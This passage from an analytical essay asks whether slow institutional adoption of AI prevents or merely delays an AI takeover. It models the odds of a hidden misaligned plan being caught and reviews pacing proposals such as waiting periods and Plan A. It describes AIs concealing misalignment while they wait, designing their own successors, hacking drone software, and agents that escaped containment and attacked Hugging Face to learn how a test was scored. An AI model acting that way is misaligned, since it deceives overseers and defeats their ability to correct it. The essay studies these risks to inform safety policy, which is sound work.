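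Raw materials shouldn't hold back the first robots. If a robot weighs 70 kilograms, a million of them weigh as much as about 35,000 cars, and the United States makes about a million cars a month. A much larger robot economy would need new mines. Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even a big rise in its cost would barely slow growth. This argument addresses cost better than delay, because a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. A government could shorten that by waiving permits, which account for some of the time.

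Electricity supply would limit the economy as a whole more than it would limit the robots. If each robot used half a kilowatt, 30 million would need 15 gigawatts, about 1% of the 1,340 gigawatts of American generating capacity in the AI 2027 scenario. The factories, steel mills and data centres would need far more. In Binder's model of a rapid build-up, which starts from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

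Special economic zones can remove permits and planning disputes inside their borders, but they depend on power lines, ports and mines elsewhere. Local opponents have already delayed dozens of American data centres, as Ferguson reported, and they could also delay a transmission line across their land. A government could override them, but that would increase public anger. Binder thinks competition would eventually defeat such resistance, because a state or country that banned the robots would fall behind as its neighbours got rich. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* describes Binder's estimate of roughly annual doubling as holding even under heavy regulation.

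Chip plants are probably the hardest part to copy. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in 2020 and began large-scale production there at the end of 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips and had the American government's support. It also bought its most important machines from companies that had spent decades developing them. To manage without people, an AI would have to make those machines and their parts too.

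Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. AI 2027 describes production of a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, which is above the plausible range and comes two years earlier. But that figure includes other kinds of robot, and Denain and Rivière's estimates deliberately leave out superintelligent managers and robots that help to build robots.

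The AI 2027 robot forecast therefore looks too fast by a few years, not decades, provided someone makes a robot good enough to create such demand. A few companies may be close, but Tesla's trouble with robot hands suggests making one could still take a while.

A large robot workforce wouldn't automatically make an AI independent of people. Binder considers a case where machines can do nineteen of every twenty tasks. People freed from those nineteen could do the remaining one, so production could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer to doubts about rapid economic growth. But an AI running such an economy couldn't safely kill everyone, because it would still need people for the work its machines couldn't do.

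## Whether slow adoption would prevent a takeover or delay it

If useful robots arrive five years later than AI 2027 supposes, an AI that needs robots has to wait five more years, and it may be willing to. Whether the delay makes people safer depends on what they learn in those years and what they do about it.

### Preventing and delaying

Slow adoption prevents a takeover if it keeps the AI's power permanently below what a takeover requires, or if people use the extra time to discover that the AI is misaligned and successfully retrain it, replace it or shut it down. Retraining that only hides the warning signs, like OpenBrain's retraining of Agent-4, doesn't count. If neither condition is met, slow adoption only delays the takeover.

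Slow adoption would still be valuable if it only delayed a takeover. If a takeover that kills nearly everyone came in 2040 instead of 2030, billions of people would live ten years longer.

Slow adoption alone is unlikely to keep an AI's power low permanently. Factories took about 40 years to make good use of electricity, but they eventually did. For an AI's power to stay low, institutions would have to keep refusing it certain roles long after it had become very good at them. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to, but that would take a deliberate decision, which an institution that is merely slow hasn't made. Slow adoption is more likely to prevent a takeover by giving people time to catch the AI.

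### The chance that a hidden plan survives

A simple model, which is only illustrative and doesn't come from any of the scenarios, shows how much depends on the chance of discovering an AI's hidden plan. Suppose the AI can't carry out its plan until institutions depend on the AI enough, which takes T years. If people discover the plan and correct the AI at a yearly rate h, the chance that the plan survives until the AI can act is exp(−hT).

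| Yearly rate of discovery and correction | Chance of surviving 1 year | Chance of surviving 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| h = 0.5 | 61% | Under 1% |

If people are good at catching an AI's takeover plans, ten years of slow adoption almost amounts to prevention. If they are bad at it, a plan will probably survive the ten years, and if they have no chance of catching it, no delay helps.

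Delay is less useful than an average would suggest, because nobody knows the value of h, the yearly rate at which a takeover plan would be caught. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01. At the average rate of 0.255, a plan would have about an 8% chance of surviving ten years. The true chance is about 46%, because a plan with an h of 0.01 has about a 90% chance of surviving. Ten years of delay would therefore mostly remove the plans that were easy to catch.

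### When the AI needs less and less help

How far slow adoption would hinder a takeover also depends on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI needs less human help. Agent-5, in "AI 2027", needs officials to take its advice, while Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, needs almost no willing help outside the company that built it.

Suppose adoption is now a hundredth of what the AI needs to take over. Adoption grows at a yearly rate r, and the amount the AI needs falls at a yearly rate g. After t years, adoption has grown by a factor of exp(rt) and the requirement has shrunk by a factor of exp(gt). Adoption reaches the requirement when the two factors multiply to 100, which takes ln(100)/(r + g), or about 4.6/(r + g), years.

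| Growth of adoption | Fall in what the AI needs | Years until they meet | Chance the plan survives if h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | g = 0 | 9 | 63% |
| r = 0.1 | g = 0 | 46 | 10% |
| r = 0.5 | g = 1 | 3.1 | 86% |
| r = 0.1 | g = 1 | 4.2 | 81% |

Adoption grows by about 65% a year when r is 0.5 and by about 11% when r is 0.1. If the AI needs the same amount of help every year, the slower growth gives people 37 more years, in which even a low rate of discovery catches most plans. If g is 1, the AI needs a little over a third as much help each year as the year before, and the slower growth gives people about 13 more months.

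Slowing the AI's own progress delays the meeting point more in that case. With r at 0.5, cutting g from 1 to 0.1 moves it from 3.1 years to 7.7. Someone who expects superintelligence soon should expect a high g. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't greatly outperform people who use AI, g should be close to zero, and it is reasonable to put a lot of trust in slow adoption.

The model treats adoption as one quantity, although a single minister who relies on an AI may matter more than a million people who use it for emails. It also treats r, g and h as constant and independent, but a more capable AI could speed up its own adoption and hide its plans better, which would raise r and lower h. Slow adoption might also lower h, since fewer people would be able to notice something wrong. Better tools for inspecting AI would raise h.

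Correction is also more final in the model than it would be in reality, where a company that shuts down one misaligned AI might train another the same way. An AI that expects to be caught might also act early despite a low chance of success, as Agent-4 does in Veld's story when its chance is only 10%.

### How a delay can fail

The simplest way for an AI to take over despite slow adoption is to wait, as Agent-5 does. In a podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo calls it quite plausible that real AI agents would hide their misalignment in the same way.

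Waiting to take over is hard for an AI because companies replace their models every few months. Over ten years, a plan might have to pass through 20 generations of models. If each replacement had a 10% chance of ending the plan, only about 12% of plans would survive. In AI 2027, Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing its own successor, which is another reason the research handover matters so much. Ending one model's plan wouldn't make the next model safe, since it could develop hidden goals of its own.

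The AI might also find another route to power. If a general refuses to let it direct drones, it could try to break into the software that controls them. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI aren't necessarily well defended against this, because an office that takes ten years to adopt a new system may be running ten-year-old software with flaws that a capable AI could find quickly.

A less cautious country could adopt the AI first. In Veld's story, the governments that take in Agent-4 give it weapons that the United States has refused it. A cautious country can keep an AI out of its own ministries and power grid and still be threatened by one that controls another country's army.

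*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) makes a similar argument about development. "SURA" is Alexander's label for the view that careful AI companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, even if their rivals carry on. He would prefer a global pause. If that is impossible, he wants the careful companies to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts (two or six months in his examples) and spend that time on alignment research, using their most advanced AIs.

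Kokotajlo is more hopeful that one country could slow down by itself, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If American companies publish or leak fewer new methods, Chinese companies have less to copy. This reasoning applies to development but hardly at all to adoption, since a Chinese ministry can start to rely on an AI whether or not an American agency does.

### What people could do with the time

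The most obvious use of a delay is to solve alignment. When Rodriguez asked why companies couldn't fix each problem in a month or two as it appeared, Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. He also expects safety to have drawbacks, much as seat belts make a car more expensive, and one of them may be extra time. He thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers alone might not finish in a decade. He finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

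Slow adoption by ministries and factories gives researchers more time only after the dangerous AI already exists. If Agent-5 appeared in 2027 whatever the government did, and officials took until 2037 to trust it, researchers would have ten extra years. But throughout those years Agent-5 would be running in OpenBrain's data centres and doing most of the alignment research itself. A year of research before such an AI exists is much more useful than a year afterwards, because researchers don't have to wonder whether their assistant is sabotaging the work.

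A delay could also let a second developer, whose AI is better tested, catch up, as in Veld's scenario, but this helps only if the second AI's goals are actually better.

Slow adoption would give institutions time to set limits on what AI may do, but they are slow at this too. A legislature that takes five years to approve an AI system for its own use may take as long to pass a law on AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The hobbits are trying to rouse him because an army is already cutting down his forest.

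### What happened after agents broke into Hugging Face

All of this assumes that people correct the problems they discover. An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence on whether they do. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

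The agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, and no institution had to adopt them first. However, they weren't patient, and they weren't trying to take over anything.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its work on frontier models, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". The same article reports that by 3 September, less than two months after the break-in, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap" towards AGI.

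AI companies are reluctant to slow down partly because each fears the others. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus in the industry that progress might soon have to slow, but that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the labs to escape this dilemma by jointly negotiating a framework for pacing their work, with outsiders checking compliance.

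California did not sue OpenAI until 16 November, about four months after the break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The President had signed a voluntary accord with the companies in September, but Amodei was still asking Congress for a law at the end of November.

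The company reacted within days, but its reaction lasted only a few weeks, and the authorities reacted within months. This is a fairly good response to a failure that did limited damage. It would have been far too slow in the AI 2027 scenario, where Agent-5 exists within about two months of Agent-4.

The incident was also unusually easy to recognise. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company, so people could see that something was wrong without a theory of the agents' hidden goals. Evidence against a patient AI would probably look more like the odd test results that OpenBrain's safety team presents in October 2027, when the committee votes to carry on.

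In the model, h is the yearly rate at which people discover hidden plans and correct them. If people discover plans at a yearly rate of 0.5 but act decisively on only one discovery in ten, h is 0.05. A plan's chance of surviving ten years is then 61%, compared with under 1% if people acted on every discovery. Better detection tools would help little if companies kept finding reasons to continue.

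### Slowing AI on purpose

Most institutional slowness is unplanned, and it can end when someone with enough authority loses patience. People who slow AI deliberately can choose which step to slow and make the next step conditional on a test.

Deliberate delays can still slow the wrong step. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. American officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full release and offer it in restricted tiers. Limits like these slow external deployment and can stop criminals or foreign governments from using a model, but the company can go on using it for its own research.

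The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, concerns the pace of AI development rather than adoption. In it, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

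The signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI later, but they didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. This request is modest, but it makes sense if the tools for slowing AI take years to build. Without them, a president who decided in 2028 that AI was moving too fast would have no way to check whether China had slowed down too.

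### Amodei's waiting period

In November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators working inside AI companies. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

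*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that one proposed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves.

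The wait would delay the handover of research to Agent-4, which the takeover in AI 2027 depends on most. OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September 2027, so under this rule it couldn't use Agent-4 for research until November or December. Agent-3 could continue the research at about half the speed, so Agent-5 would be delayed by only 30 to 45 days. The greater benefit is that Agent-4 wouldn't yet have started work on Agent-5 when the safety team's memo leaked in October. But Agent-4 could still be guarding OpenBrain's network by then, unless the rule also covered security work.

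Waiting doesn't reveal much by itself. If h, the yearly rate of detection, is 0.5, people would catch a hidden plan within 90 days about 12% of the time, and if h is 0.05, about 1% of the time. For the wait to help, people would have to test the system unusually intensely during it, which is presumably why Amodei wants it alongside audits and evaluators with the same access as employees.

An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Raschka found that the best downloadable Chinese model trailed the best closed models by three months, which is about as long as a 90-day wait. The United States wouldn't lose all of that lead, since research would continue with older models, but politicians who think a small lead is decisive might not accept losing any.

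Anthropic has started to slow down on a small scale. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on future models. It has also delayed training its next generation by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work on security and alignment goes badly. The company is moving more than 100 people to that work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

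Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is very short compared with the years Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model.

### Slow development with fast adoption

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which then arrives in 2040. When the project announced the scenario, it said superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

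In Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones, and move the chips to data centres that each side can inspect. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. After a pause, both countries let AI improve again under a shared ceiling, which they raise together until the mid-2030s. They stop when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and have those AIs work on alignment inside data centres they can't escape from, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them.

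Adoption is fast in this plan. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and governments have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year, about as fast as Binder thinks a robot economy could grow. Spreading AI widely is one of the plan's four principles, along with buying time, making research transparent and keeping progress reversible. AI companies are automating their own jobs first, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be much better if they automated other people's jobs first and their own last.

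Although AI 2027 is a story about a government that adopts AI too quickly, its authors also want to avoid a large gap between the AI that a few companies have and the AI that everyone else uses and understands. In the story, slow adoption before 2027 contributes to such a gap, which is why so few people can judge Agent-4.

Wide adoption gives misaligned AIs more opportunities. If adoption doubled every year, the hundredfold gap in the model would close in under seven years, even if the AIs never became more capable. Plan A therefore depends on a high h. Companies would have to publish how they train their AIs, so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods and governments could ban them. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports the plan on these grounds, arguing that people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them. But transparency helps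 less if an AI has a dangerous goal that no researcher can detect. The main worry in AI 2040, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, is a harmful design that gets past every safeguard.

| Source of the delay | Effect on development | Effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary institutional slowness | Small, unless AI has to learn on the job or companies run short of money | Slows it outside AI companies |
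| Limits on releasing Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Small | Slows it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None yet, but could make a slowdown possible | None |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Slows it | Slows it only inside AI companies |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Slows it for about a decade | Allows it to be very fast |

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a treaty that would stop development more completely but also leave adoption alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI.

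### How long a deliberate delay can last

Even if slowing development is safer, Plan A doesn't stop it for fifty years. Alexander's main reason is that the deal would fall apart. The arms-control agreements START and New START lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also have hidden the remaining 1.5% of its computing power, which the AI Futures Project thinks could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improved, a superintelligence might eventually need so little hardware that nobody could find it. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project expects that even a well-run complete halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

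In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A makes the deal's collapse more dangerous. Companies would stop improving their software just before an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that produces Agent-5 in AI 2027, but keep building data centres. If the deal then failed, they would have far more computing power, and the explosion might go ten times faster.

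The AI Futures Project's answer is to make sure the new data centres don't outlast the deal. In AI 2040, China builds its new ones in Canada and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia, so that each country can threaten the other's. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers before the other could seize them. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable.

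Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the probability of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

Unplanned delay can also make later adoption more dangerous. Suppose a defence ministry rejects an AI in 2028 because the paperwork is too difficult, while companies keep improving their models. In 2035 a frightened government waives the paperwork, and the ministry has to decide how far to trust a system seven years more advanced than the one it rejected, without any experience of the models in between.
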